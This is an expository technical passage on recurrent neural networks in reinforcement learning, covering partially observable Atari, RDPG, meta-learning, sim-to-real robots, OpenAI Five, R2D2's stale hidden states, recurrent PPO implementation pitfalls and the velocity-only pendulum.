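Four screens seemed to show everything that matters in each of the 49 games, so Hausknecht and Stone made the games partially observable by blanking each screen with probability one half. On this flickering version of Pong, they compared the LSTM agent with a DQN that received a stack of ten screens, so both could use the same history.

They compared the two kinds of agent on nine ordinary games and ten flickering ones. Only four of the 19 differences were statistically significant, two in each direction:

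| Game | LSTM, one screen at a time | Stacked screens |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 |
| Flickering Pong | 12.1 | −9.9 |
| Flickering Beam Rider | 618 | 1,686 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so in the flickering version the LSTM agent usually won and the other usually lost. In Frostbite, the LSTM agent learned to finish the first level reliably after about 12,000 episodes. Its lead disappeared with flickering screens, where the scores were 414 and 436. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has "no systematic benefit" over stacking, and they did not explain what made Pong and Frostbite different. Stacking is also still practical for ten steps of context, so the experiments did not test the long gaps for which the LSTM was designed.

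Recurrence did help when the observations got worse after training. All agents trained on ordinary games lost points on flickering ones, but the LSTM agents kept a larger share of their scores at every level of flicker. However, they took longer to train. One backward pass took 77 milliseconds with ten unrolled steps, compared with 27 milliseconds for a DQN with ten stacked screens.

The LSTM was not clearly the best recurrent network for value learning either. *An Empirical Comparison of Neural Architectures for Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Steckelmacher and Vrancx, 2015) compared it with the GRU and a third gated design in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent observes its horizontal position but not its vertical one. There, with Q-learning and a fixed starting point, the GRU agent took 1,726 episodes on average to learn a good policy, while the LSTM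 agent took 2,845. The GRU also ran about twice as fast, and the LSTM was never significantly better in any setting. These networks, too, received only the last ten observations.

### Actor and critic as functions of the history

Q-learning picks the action with the highest value, which is easy when a joystick has only a few positions to compare but hard when a motor accepts any torque within a range. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015) solved this problem with two recurrent networks. The actor $\mu_\theta(\tau_t)$ maps the history to one definite action, and the critic $Q_\omega(\tau_t,a)$ estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ after that history. They called the method the recurrent deterministic policy gradient, or RDPG.

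The critic learns much as in DQN. Its target for step $t$ is

$$\hat Q_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma\,Q_{\omega'}\big(\tau_{t+1},\mu_{\theta'}(\tau_{t+1})\big),$$

where the primes mark target networks that slowly follow the trained ones. The actor's weights move in the direction

$$\sum_t\frac{\partial Q_\omega(\tau_t,a)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=\mu_\theta(\tau_t)}\;\frac{\partial\mu_\theta(\tau_t)}{\partial\theta}.$$

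The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate. If slightly more torque would raise the estimate, the update increases the torque. The second factor is the effect of the weights on the action, which backpropagation through time traces back to earlier observations. Wierstra's policy gradient has to try different actions and compare their returns, while here the critic's slope gives the direction of the update. But the critic then needs a good memory of its own. If its estimate doesn't depend on the signal at the start of a T-maze, its slope is the same for both signals, and the updates don't train the actor to store the signal either.

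The agent explores by adding noise to its actions and stores complete episodes in a replay buffer. Like Lin, Heess and colleagues replayed each episode from its first step, and they passed gradients through the whole episode. This was practical because the episodes were short, between 80 and 350 steps in the tasks for which they give a length. Old episodes contain histories that the current policy would no longer produce. Heess and colleagues suspected that this biases a recurrent agent more than a memoryless one, but training still worked. They gave the actor and the critic entirely separate networks because updates for one might damage features that the other relies on.

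In the simplest test, the agent had to swing up a pendulum while observing its angle but not its velocity, and it succeeded. In the second, it had to swing up a pole on a cart, again without velocities, and the pole's length changed between episodes. The agent could infer the length only from how the pole responded. RDPG with an LSTM solved this task every time. With a plain recurrent network it did considerably worse, presumably because gradients vanished over the 350 steps. A memoryless agent failed entirely without the velocities and solved the task only part of the time when Heess and colleagues provided them, so the LSTM's memory was useful for more than estimating velocity.

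Other tasks required the agent to remember information. In one, a simulated arm had to reach a target shown only in the first of 80 steps. In another, based on the Morris water maze, a standard memory test for rodents, the agent searched a round pool for an invisible platform. After five steps on the platform, it was moved to a random place in the pool and had to find the platform again. The recurrent agents found it much faster on the second and third attempts than on the first. The memoryless agent learned a limited way of searching but could not use the platform's location after finding it.

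RDPG learned successfully from training targets built from the critic's own estimates, which Wierstra and colleagues had avoided. Heess and colleagues also trained a randomised counterpart of RDPG, and the two did about equally well, including in the water maze. This was evidence against the common assumption that an agent needs a randomised policy to search for something it can't see.

### Learning to adapt through the hidden state

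The pole length is unobserved but stays fixed for a whole episode, and the agent learns about it by acting. At the end of 2016, two groups extended this idea from an unknown length to an unknown task. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained LSTM agents on families of related tasks, with a new task in each episode. Besides the observation, the network received its previous action and the reward for it. The training algorithm adjusted the weights slowly over thousands of tasks. They then froze the weights and tested the agent on new tasks, where any further improvement had to come from its hidden state. Hochreiter and colleagues had shown the same effect in supervised learning in 2001.

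The simplest family consisted of two-armed bandits. The agent has two levers, each of which pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability, and must find the better one without wasting too many pulls on the other. An LSTM with 48 units trained on 20,000 such bandits, with 100 pulls each. On new bandits it lost less reward than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These results are averages over the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance.

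Another bandit task had eleven arms. Nine gave a reward of 1, one gave 5, and the eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, an amount that encoded which arm gave 5. The expected reward was 1.4 for a random pull among the first ten arms and only 0.55 for the informative arm. With five pulls available, the trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the best arm four times. UCB and Thompson sampling could not use the informative arm's reward to identify the best arm.

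The most demanding task was modelled on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. In each trial the agent saw two unfamiliar images, and the same one brought the reward throughout the episode, whichever side it appeared on. The first choice had to be a guess, but the best networks always chose correctly from the second trial on, even with images they had never seen in training. Gradients reached back 100 steps, in which a good agent completes three to five trials. Training was unreliable. With the best settings, 43% of runs with a two-layer LSTM reached maximum performance, compared with 26% for a single layer.

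In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a GRU with 256 units and kept its hidden state across several episodes of the same task. In small random mazes, the agent took an average of 52 steps to find the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, although it sometimes failed to retain the target's location. Results varied greatly with the initial weights.

Duan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a GRU on bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls. It collected a reward of 439, compared with 464 for the Gittins index and 250 for random choice. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as the Gittins index. The GRU could therefore represent a better strategy, but the reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to find the weights for it.

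Duan and colleagues describe their set-up as a POMDP because the unknown task is an unobserved state. The idea outlasted the particular networks, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it from RL² to DeepMind's later Adaptive Agent.

### Robots trained under randomised physics

Such adaptation was useful in robotics. Reinforcement learning needs more trials than a real robot can run without breaking, so engineers train in simulation, but a simulator never matches the robot exactly. One remedy is to vary the simulator's physics at random, so that the real robot is another variation. A policy with memory can then infer the current physics and adjust.

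In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 quantities in the simulator, including masses, friction and the time between actions. The policy had 128 LSTM units, and they trained it with RDPG on whole episodes of 100 steps. The critic also received the true physical parameters, which are available in simulation but not on the real robot. It could use them because the agent needs its critic only during training.

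| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% (28 trials) |
| Memoryless, last 8 steps as input | 87% | 70% (20 trials) |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% (12 trials) |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% (10 trials) |

The observations already included velocities, so the memory served mainly to identify the physics. On the real arm, the LSTM policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the policy with an eight-step window in 14 of 20, a difference that could be due to chance. Randomisation had a much clearer effect. When Peng and colleagues fixed the time between actions during training but still randomised the other parameters, the LSTM policy's success rate on the real arm fell to 29%.

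OpenAI applied the same approach to a five-fingered robot hand, which had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another without dropping it. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, used separate actor and critic networks, each with 512 LSTM units, and trained them with PPO on sequences of ten steps, or 0.8 seconds. Again the critic received extra information from the simulator. In ten trials on the real hand, the LSTM policy achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 3.5 for a memoryless policy trained with an LSTM critic and 3 when both policy and critic were memoryless. The LSTM policy's results ranged from 1 to 50, and the experimenters tested the three versions at different times on a robot that often broke and changed a little with each repair. But the gap is large, and the memoryless policies often got stuck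 until time ran out.

In a simulation without randomisation, the memoryless policy learned as fast as the LSTM and reached the same level. This is good evidence that the memory helped with the unknown physics rather than with the velocities, which the policy did not observe with or without randomisation. Andrychowicz and colleagues also used the LSTM's hidden state to predict whether a simulated block was larger or smaller than average. After the policy had handled the block for five seconds, the prediction was correct in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The sizes differed from the standard by at most 5%. This test shows that the hidden state contained information about the block's size, but not that the policy used it.

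By 2020, many roboticists assumed that recurrence was useful. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) cites the Atari, RDPG and puck-pushing results as evidence that recurrent networks outperform memoryless ones "on a variety of robotic control tasks". In its own experiments with the two-legged robot Cassie, LSTM policies walked reliably on the real robot only if they had been trained with randomised physics. Without it, they earned clearly more reward in simulation than memoryless policies, but on the real robot they walked for an average of 11.7 seconds, while the memoryless policies walked for 12.3. The LSTM had adapted to peculiarities of the simulator. After training with 61 randomised parameters, all ten LSTM policies walked for at least 40 seconds. Memoryless policies trained the same way shook so much that the experimenters did not evaluate them on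 the robot.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI trained the hand with the software it had built for OpenAI Five, an agent for the computer game Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five compete on a map, and each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps for the agent. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer with 4,096 units. The actor and critic share this LSTM. A separate copy of the network, with its own hidden state, controls each of the team's five characters.

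Berner and colleagues trained OpenAI Five with PPO on games against itself, in batches of up to three million steps. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions 2–0 at a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 characters. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. How much the LSTM contributed is unknown. Berner and colleagues say they made many large design choices without full tests, and in their main experiments they varied the batch size, the age of the data and the discount factor, but not the memory.

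The context length was only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, yet performance improved when the discount factor was changed so that rewards 6 to 12 minutes away still counted. This was possible because truncation limits what the network learns to store, but not how far back the critic can pass its value estimates. The network could still retain a glimpse of an enemy for a minute, but only by storing it in ways it had learned from shorter gaps.

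Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the hidden state by training small networks to predict events from it, such as the destruction of a particular building. These networks often predicted the team's next objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and they were more accurate with hidden states from later in training. In one match against the champions, they predicted an attack on the enemy's central towers 55 seconds before it was about to succeed. But the hidden state also reflects the current observation, which contains about 16,000 values and reveals a lot about where a team is heading. The paper does not compare these predictions with ones made from that observation alone, so it isn't clear how much of the plan was stored in memory.

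DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level in the strategy game StarCraft II at about the same time. Berner and colleagues report that it also had an LSTM core to deal with hidden information and learned partly by an actor-critic method. Its critic received the full game state, including information the actor did not receive, which improved training. Neither system used a hierarchy of actions, with one level choosing goals and another carrying them out. Many researchers had expected games this long to require one, and Raiman and colleagues call its absence surprising.

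Training OpenAI Five also showed that experience goes out of date quickly. At first, the machines that played the games sent in their data only after a complete match, when it could be hours old and the gradients from it were often useless or harmful. Later they sent data every 256 steps. In smaller tests, even a delay of a few minutes, or about eight versions of the network, slowed learning significantly. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from ever playing competently. Berner and colleagues suggested looking for training methods that tolerate older data.

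## From 2018: training from stored experience when the memory keeps changing

A replay buffer lets an agent learn from the same experience many times. This is straightforward for a memoryless agent, because each stored step (an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation) remains a correct record of how the environment responded, however much the network changes afterwards.

A recurrent agent also needs the hidden state it had at that step, which its own network computed. Suppose a T-maze agent has a single memory unit that holds +0.9 after the signal for "up" and −0.9 after the signal for "down". After thousands of updates, the signs may have swapped and the actor's weights changed to match. If the program replays the end of an old episode from the saved +0.9, the current actor will treat that value as "down", although the agent turned up and collected the reward. The update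 then teaches the actor to turn up when its memory holds "down". A complete swap is an extreme case, but any change in how the network codes its memory makes the saved states less accurate. Throwing them away doesn't help by itself, because a sequence cut from the middle of an episode then has no valid starting state.

Lin and later Heess and colleagues avoided the problem by replaying whole episodes. Hausknecht and Stone started ten-step sequences from a zero state and saw little difference. Song (2017), in *Recurrent Deterministic Policy Gradient Method for Bipedal Locomotion on Rough Terrain Challenge*, tried a compromise on a simulated two-legged robot crossing stairs, gaps and hurdles. Before each eight-step training sequence, the program started the LSTMs at zero and ran them through up to 120 earlier steps without computing gradients. This "scanning", which Song took from work on video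 games, sped up learning and raised the final reward. With scanning, the best agent finished the course in 23.5% of attempts, or 32.5% when its replay buffer also held experience from other trained agents. RDPG without scanning never learned to walk, but it also used a different training target. A memoryless agent finished in 28% of attempts without other agents' experience and 11.5% with it, so the experiment is better evidence for scanning than for recurrence.

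### R2D2 and its starting states

Steven Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind examined the question more systematically in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN). R2D2 is a deep Q-network with an LSTM after its convolutional layers. Many copies of the agent play at once and send their experience to one replay buffer, from which a single learner trains. The buffer holds 80-step sequences. Adjacent sequences overlap by 40 steps, and none crosses the end of an episode.

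Kapturowski and colleagues decided against replaying whole episodes because episodes differ greatly in length and the steps within one are strongly correlated. They compared the alternatives in experiments. A zero start sets the hidden state to zero at the beginning of every sequence. The stored-state method saves the agent's hidden state with each sequence and starts from that. Burn-in, their name for what Song called scanning, runs the current network over the preceding steps and trains only on the steps that follow. It can begin from zero or from a stored state. If it begins from a stored state, that state should be the one saved at the start of the burn-in steps, not at the start of the training steps, as *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) explains.

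For example, a 100-step episode might be cut into five sequences of 20 steps, with a burn-in of ten steps. To train on steps 61 to 80, each method prepares the hidden state as follows.

| Method | Where the hidden state comes from | Earlier steps it can reflect | Steps the network runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | Zero before step 1, then steps 1–60 with current weights | 1–60 | 80 |
| Zero start | Zero before step 61 | none | 20 |
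| Stored state | Saved after step 60, computed with old weights | 1–60 | 20 |
| Burn-in from zero | Zero before step 51, then steps 51–60 with current weights | 51–60 | 30 |
| Stored state and burn-in | Saved after step 50, then steps 51–60 with current weights | 1–60 | 30 |

For steps 1 to 20 the methods agree, because the episode begins with a hidden state of zero. If the agent saw an important signal at step 5, starting from zero loses it in the other four sequences. Burn-in from zero must be at least 16 steps long to recover the signal for steps 21 to 40, so ten steps are too few. The two methods with stored states keep the signal, but as the old network encoded it. None of the four methods that cut the episode trains the network at step 5 to store the signal for use at step 70, because the gradient stops at step 61. Only replaying the whole episode, with gradients through all of it,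 trains the network to do this.

Burn-in can correct a stale state only as fast as the LSTM forgets it. With a forget gate at 0.9, about 1.5% of an error in the memory cell's starting content remains after 40 steps, but at 0.99, 67% remains. A long burn-in therefore works well for agents with short memories, but an agent with a long memory still depends on the state it started from.

To measure the damage, Kapturowski and colleagues computed the discrepancy in Q-values at step $i$ of a sequence,

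$$\Delta Q_i=\frac{\big\lVert q(\hat h_i)-q(h_i)\big\rVert_2}{\big|\max_{a,j}\,q_a(\hat h_j)\big|}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state the agent had at that step while playing, $\hat h_i$ is the one the program computes in training from the chosen starting state, and $q$ gives one value per action. Dividing by the largest Q-value in the sequence makes the discrepancy comparable across tasks with different rewards. They measured it at the first and last training steps of sequences from several first-person tasks in DeepMind Lab.

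Starting from a zero state gave by far the largest discrepancy at the first step. By the last step, after the LSTM had seen 80 observations, the discrepancy was much smaller but still larger than with stored states. Burn-in from zero reduced the discrepancy at the first step, made little difference at the last, and noticeably improved the agents' scores. Longer sequences without burn-in did not bring the same benefit, so Kapturowski and colleagues suspected that burn-in helps by preventing updates based on the badly wrong outputs just after a zero start. Stored states helped more than burn-in from zero, and combining stored states with burn-in gave the most reliable gains.

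R2D2 scored above the human reference in 52 of the 57 Atari games, more than any agent before it, and its median score was about four times the previous best. It also matched the best published results on 30 DeepMind Lab tasks. Agent57, a successor, passed the human reference in all 57 Atari games in 2020. In tests on a few Atari games, removing the LSTM badly hurt R2D2's peak score and learning speed, while a smaller discount factor and clipped rewards had more mixed effects. The LSTM's effect is surprising, since most Atari games hide little from an agent that sees four screens at a time. Kapturowski and colleagues suggested that training a recurrent network may also improve what the agent learns to extract from each image.

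### How much do stale states matter?

Later results are mixed, since the importance of a good starting state depends on the task. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another method, which uses gradients to adjust each stored hidden state to better fit the training objective. This made little difference compared with leaving the states stale. The paper also discusses which starting state to give the target network in Q-learning. Its experiments used the state saved for the main network, although the two networks have different weights.

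At the other extreme, *NashDreamer* (2026), an agent for two-player games with hidden information, always replays from the first step. In such a game, a player infers the opponent's hidden position from all the opponent's moves so far, and a sequence that starts in the middle lacks the earlier moves. Old data also has a problem that correcting the network's hidden state can't fix, because what a move reveals depends on the opponent's policy at the time, and that policy has since changed. Reweighting the old games can correct for this, but the weights multiply along the game, so the estimates become noisier as games get longer and the data gets older.

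The length of the burn-in also matters outside reinforcement learning. *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) gives theoretical support for this in recurrent networks generally, and in its experiments on public data sets, a tuned length performed better than the standard choices. For an agent, the right length presumably changes during training as the network learns to remember for longer.

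### The same problem in PPO

Stale states also affect PPO, an on-policy algorithm, because it takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience before discarding it. In *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*, Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2022) trained on each batch four times in one of their tasks, splitting it into eight parts each time. By the last of these 32 updates, the hidden states saved during play were 31 updates old.

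This can disable PPO's main safeguard. PPO compares the current policy with the one that collected the data, using the ratio

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\hat h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

With the usual settings, PPO stops increasing the probability of a successful action once the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeds 1.2. This clipping keeps the policy from changing too much in response to one batch. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5. The updated network, starting from a stale memory state, gives it 0.55, so the ratio is 1.1 and the update continues. If the same network ran through the episode from the first step, its memory would be different, and the probability might be 0.7. The true ratio would then be 1.4, and clipping should already have stopped the increase.

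Ndousse (2020) made this argument in *Stale hidden states in PPO-LSTM* and added that stale states also distort early stopping. Many PPO programs use the KL divergence to estimate how far the policy has moved, and end the update when it has moved too far. Stale states make this estimate wrong. Ndousse's remedy was to recompute the hidden states every few gradient steps. This takes much less computation than in R2D2, because PPO's buffer holds only the latest batch.

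Ndousse tested the remedy in two small grid worlds, with three runs each. In the first, the agent had to find a goal among obstacles. Without the refresh, each update changed the policy much more, but the rewards were similar, probably because the task hardly needs memory. In the second, the agent had to find several goals and then visit them in a repeating cycle. With stale states, each update changed the policy about ten times as much as in the first task, and refreshing the states made a huge difference to the reward.

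Pleines and colleagues could not reproduce a benefit of this size. They used two tasks. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees a list of movement commands and must then carry them out in order. In the other, it watches several dances and must identify one of them. Refreshing the hidden states and advantages in every second pass over the data improved the results slightly, but they judged the gain not worth the extra computation. When they made more passes to exploit the fresher data, performance became much worse. They suggested that stale states may matter less on-policy than off-policy, and noted that Ndousse had normalised the advantages differently.

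The two experiments also differed in how often they refreshed the hidden states. Ndousse recomputed them within each pass, while the other experiment did so between passes, which leaves them up to seven updates old by the end of the next pass. Neither experiment had many tasks or runs. Someone training a recurrent PPO agent can check, as Ndousse did, how much the policy changes in each update when the hidden states are fresh. If the change is much larger than the clipping is meant to allow, refreshing is an obvious thing to try.

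Some programs use R2D2's methods instead. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trains one policy to control simulated robots with many different bodies. It uses PPO, cuts the collected experience into pieces, starts each piece from its stored hidden state and applies a burn-in.

In 2026 the problem reappeared in language models that pass hidden states from one word fragment to the next. When reinforcement learning trains such a model on text it has generated, the program can either reuse the hidden states from generation or recompute them. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes the trade-off. Reuse is fast, but it biases the result if the weights have changed, and it removes the gradient that would run through earlier states. Recomputation is exact but slow, because each state depends on the one before. *Recurrent Looped Transformer*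 (2026) specifies the exact method, recomputing all states from the beginning and discarding them after every update. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) avoids the choice by making at most one update per batch and rejecting any state saved before the latest update, which rules out PPO's repeated passes over a batch.

### Errors that do not stop the program

A recurrent PPO agent can also fail simply because of implementation mistakes. Pleines and colleagues found that published work rarely explained how to add the recurrent layer, and they described the steps where they or others might make mistakes.

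Data collection runs many copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps, 512 in this case. One copy's record may therefore contain the end of one episode, a few complete ones and the start of another. The program must split the record wherever an episode ends before cutting the episodes into training sequences. Otherwise, a sequence can contain parts of two episodes, and the LSTM will process them as one.

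Each sequence then needs the right starting state, which is zero if the sequence opens an episode and the previous sequence's final hidden state otherwise. PyTorch, the library that Pleines and colleagues used, substitutes zeros without warning if no starting state is given. They left out the starting state by mistake and report that this caused exploding gradients.

The sequences have different lengths, but the LSTM processes them together in one rectangular array. The program therefore pads the short ones with zeros. If one sequence has 20 steps and another has five, 15 of the 40 entries in the array are invented. They must not affect training, so the program multiplies each step's loss $L_t$ by a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for real steps and 0 for padding, and divides by the number of real steps:

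$$L=\frac{\sum_t m_t L_t}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

Forgetting the mask doesn't necessarily make the agent fail. Pleines and colleagues left it out when training on pole balancing with hidden velocities, a standard first test for a recurrent agent, and got fairly good results. Good results on this test therefore don't show that the code is correct.

The order of the array's dimensions also matters, because PyTorch's LSTM expects time to come first by default. If the program puts the sequences first, the network treats the opening steps of different episodes as successive steps of one episode. No error message appears, because the array still has a valid shape. Pleines and colleagues also warn against adding another activation function directly after the LSTM, whose output has already passed through one.

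Even with correct code, recurrent PPO failed completely on Searing Spotlights, another of their tasks. The agent must collect coins in the dark while avoiding moving lights, and has to work out its own position from its past moves. Recurrent PPO learned only versions of the task with stationary lights and enlarged figures.

Hidden states can also leak from one episode to the next during play. *Recurrent state lifecycle*, a page in PyTorch's documentation for the reinforcement learning library TorchRL, explains how the library prevents this. Each step has a marker that is true only for the first step of an episode. When the marker is true, the LSTM module replaces the incoming hidden state with zeros. The program stops with an error if the marker is missing, but if the marker is always false, the hidden state carries over into every new episode. In the T-maze, the agent would then enter the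 corridor with the previous episode's signal still in memory.

PyTorch calls this kind of bug usually the most painful to diagnose, because the rewards still look plausible. Typical symptoms are an agent that never learns to plan over long stretches, or a loss that starts to oscillate or diverge when the programmer lengthens the training sequences. The marker has to survive storage as well, since some data-processing steps drop entries they do not recognise. (Carrying the hidden state over is not always a mistake. RL² does so on purpose, because its successive episodes belong to the same task.)

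When TorchRL's LSTM module processes a whole sequence at once, it returns the hidden state only at the end of each stretch of an episode and fills the other positions with zeros. A program that takes a starting state from the middle of that output starts from zeros without any warning.

### The cost of replaying images

Adding an LSTM to an on-policy agent requires little extra computation. It requires much more for off-policy agents that learn from images, as *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to Be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) explains. The convolutional layers before the LSTM keep changing during training, so at each update the program has to run every image in the sequence through them again, including the burn-in images it doesn't train on.

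R2D2's batches contain 64 sequences, each with 40 steps of burn-in and 80 of training, and both the main network and the target network process them. Each batch therefore takes 15,360 passes through the convolutional layers to update 5,120 Q-values. The batches are hard to shrink because with fewer sequences, most of the updated values come from the same few episodes, and with less burn-in, the hidden states get worse.

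Clark and colleagues propose a design called RISE, which gives the LSTM inputs that never change. A small image-recognition network, trained beforehand on photographs and then frozen, converts each game screen once into 512 numbers, which the replay buffer stores. The LSTM starts from a hidden state of zero and reads the stored numbers for the last 160 steps. A separate set of trainable convolutional layers processes only the current observation. The LSTM's output determines a factor between 0 and 1 for each feature from these layers, and RISE multiplies each feature by its factor before computing the Q-values. RISE recomputes the hidden state with the current LSTM weights at every update, so it never uses a stale state, and the stored inputs can't become stale because the network that produced them is frozen.

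A RISE batch needs 512 convolutional passes to update 256 Q-values. That is two passes per value, only a third fewer than R2D2's three. RISE benefits more from sampling the 256 values at separate moments, which allows small batches that aren't highly correlated. When Clark and colleagues trained their base agent, Beyond the Rainbow (BTR), on sequences as R2D2 does, its scores fell, but less with larger batches.

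Adding RISE to BTR raised its average human-normalised score on the Atari games by 35.6%, counting only the middle half of the results. The median rose from 420% to 613% of the human reference, but the number of games above that reference rose only from 49 to 50. Dreamer-v3 and MEME reached higher medians, of about 830%. RISE's attraction is its speed, since a run of 200 million frames took 20 hours on a desktop computer.

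On a subset of five games, RISE scored 22.9% higher than BTR with an ordinary LSTM and took 84% less time. On an H100, a fast data-centre chip, one run took about 150 hours with the ordinary LSTM and 27 with RISE. The score comparison is not quite even, because the ordinary LSTM had a context length of 20 steps and RISE had 160. Clark and colleagues did not give the ordinary LSTM the longer context because each run would have taken more than 300 hours. Rainbow, an older and weaker agent, did not improve with either kind of memory.

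Their tests also bear on stale states. Adding stored hidden states to RISE, or another 80 steps of burn-in, made little difference in the five games. After 160 steps, starting from a zero state evidently no longer matters much in Atari, where there is rarely a reason to remember anything older. They also replaced the frozen network with BTR's own convolutional layers and stored those layers' outputs. The stored outputs went stale as training continued, but this lowered the scores only slightly.

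A frozen network may miss details that matter in a particular task. Clark and colleagues found that an agent did significantly worse when it had only the frozen features and no trainable layers for the current screen. The method saves time only where encoding an observation takes a lot of computation. It saves almost none for a robot that observes a few joint angles and velocities, because the computation that recurrence adds is in the LSTM itself.

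## From 2019: the pendulum observed only through its velocity

Most control tasks for recurrent agents before 2019 hid velocities and left positions visible. As with the robot on the rail, a short memory is enough to estimate a missing velocity, and an error in one estimate does not carry over to the next. Hidden positions are harder to recover because a position is a starting point plus the sum of all movements since. Every error stays in the sum, and adding up velocities never gives the starting point. In *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2019), Dongqi Han, Kenji Doya and Jun Tani tested agents on both kinds of task. Their LSTM agent did poorly at controlling a single pendulum whose angle it could not see, a task that looks very simple.

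The pendulum is a standard test problem. A rod turns freely around a fixed pivot, and a motor at the pivot has to swing it up and hold it upright. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Pendulum*, the simulator limits the motor's torque to 2 in either direction and the angular velocity to 8 radians per second. An episode lasts 200 steps and begins at a random angle, with a random velocity between −1 and 1. The motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, so the agent must rock it back and forth to build up speed. Normally the agent observes the velocity and the sine and cosine of the angle. In the velocity-only version, often called Pendulum-V, it observes only the velocity. When the velocity is zero, the rod may be standing upright, which brings the maximum reward, or hanging straight down.

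### Prediction kept apart from control

The LSTM agent, SAC-LSTM, used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. Its actor and critic shared one LSTM with 256 units. Only the actor's and critic's losses trained this LSTM, so the agent had to learn what to remember while still learning how to act.

Han and colleagues proposed to separate these two problems, as Lin had done in 1993 with an agent that used a recurrent model. Their variational recurrent model (VRM) learns to predict observations and rewards. Let $x_t$ contain both. At each step the model draws a random vector $z_t$ and combines it with the hidden state to describe $x_t$. Training maximises

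$$\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x_t\mid z_t,h_{t-1})\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z_t\mid x_t,h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\big\|\,p(z_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big]\Big).$$

The distribution $q$ can use the new observation and reward, but $p$ depends only on the hidden state and the last action. The first term favours values of $z_t$ that describe $x_t$ well. The second measures how far $q$ is from $p$, which penalises whatever the model could not have predicted. The model scores well only if its hidden state retains the parts of the past that help to predict the next observation and reward. This is close to what Sinha and Mahajan require of a summary that can replace the history.

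The full agent has two copies of the model. One trains on experience collected before the agent starts learning control, and then stays fixed. The other keeps learning. A memoryless SAC controller receives the current observation and the hidden states of both copies. The fixed copy gives the controller inputs whose meaning never changes, which was also the benefit of freezing Lin's model. The other copy can learn about situations that only a better policy reaches.

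Han and colleagues trained each agent with five random seeds. The tasks included the pendulum, a pole on a cart and three simulated walking or hopping robots (Hopper, Ant and Walker2d in their institute's published code), each with either velocities hidden or only velocities visible. When velocities were hidden, SAC-LSTM did about as well as the VRM agent on the robots. Han and colleagues attribute this to how easily an agent can estimate velocities from successive positions. When only velocities were visible, the VRM agent did significantly better. It also learned both versions of the pendulum.

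Another task, sequential target reaching, required a different kind of memory. A two-wheeled robot had to visit three targets in a fixed order. It sensed its distance and direction to each target but not which one came next, so it had to remember which it had already visited. The VRM agent reached a success rate of almost 100%, and SAC-LSTM eventually reached a similar rate after more training. The LSTM could therefore learn from rewards alone to store a fact and use it later.

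Han and colleagues offered only a brief explanation for SAC-LSTM's poor result on the velocity-only pendulum, writing that it "may suffer from the periodicity of the angle".

### Adding velocities into an angle

The remark suggests a plausible mechanism. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle from upright and $\omega_t$ the angular velocity. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so

$$\theta_t=\theta_0+0.05\sum_{k=1}^{t}\omega_k .$$

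An LSTM can compute such a sum the same way it counts letters, and the sum can drift as the count did in Weiss and colleagues' experiments.

The sum also has no natural limit. At 8 radians per second, the pendulum turns 0.4 radians per step, or 80 radians over a whole episode, which is nearly 13 full turns. But the correct torque depends only on where the rod is on the circle, so two sums that differ by a full turn, $2\pi$, require the same action.

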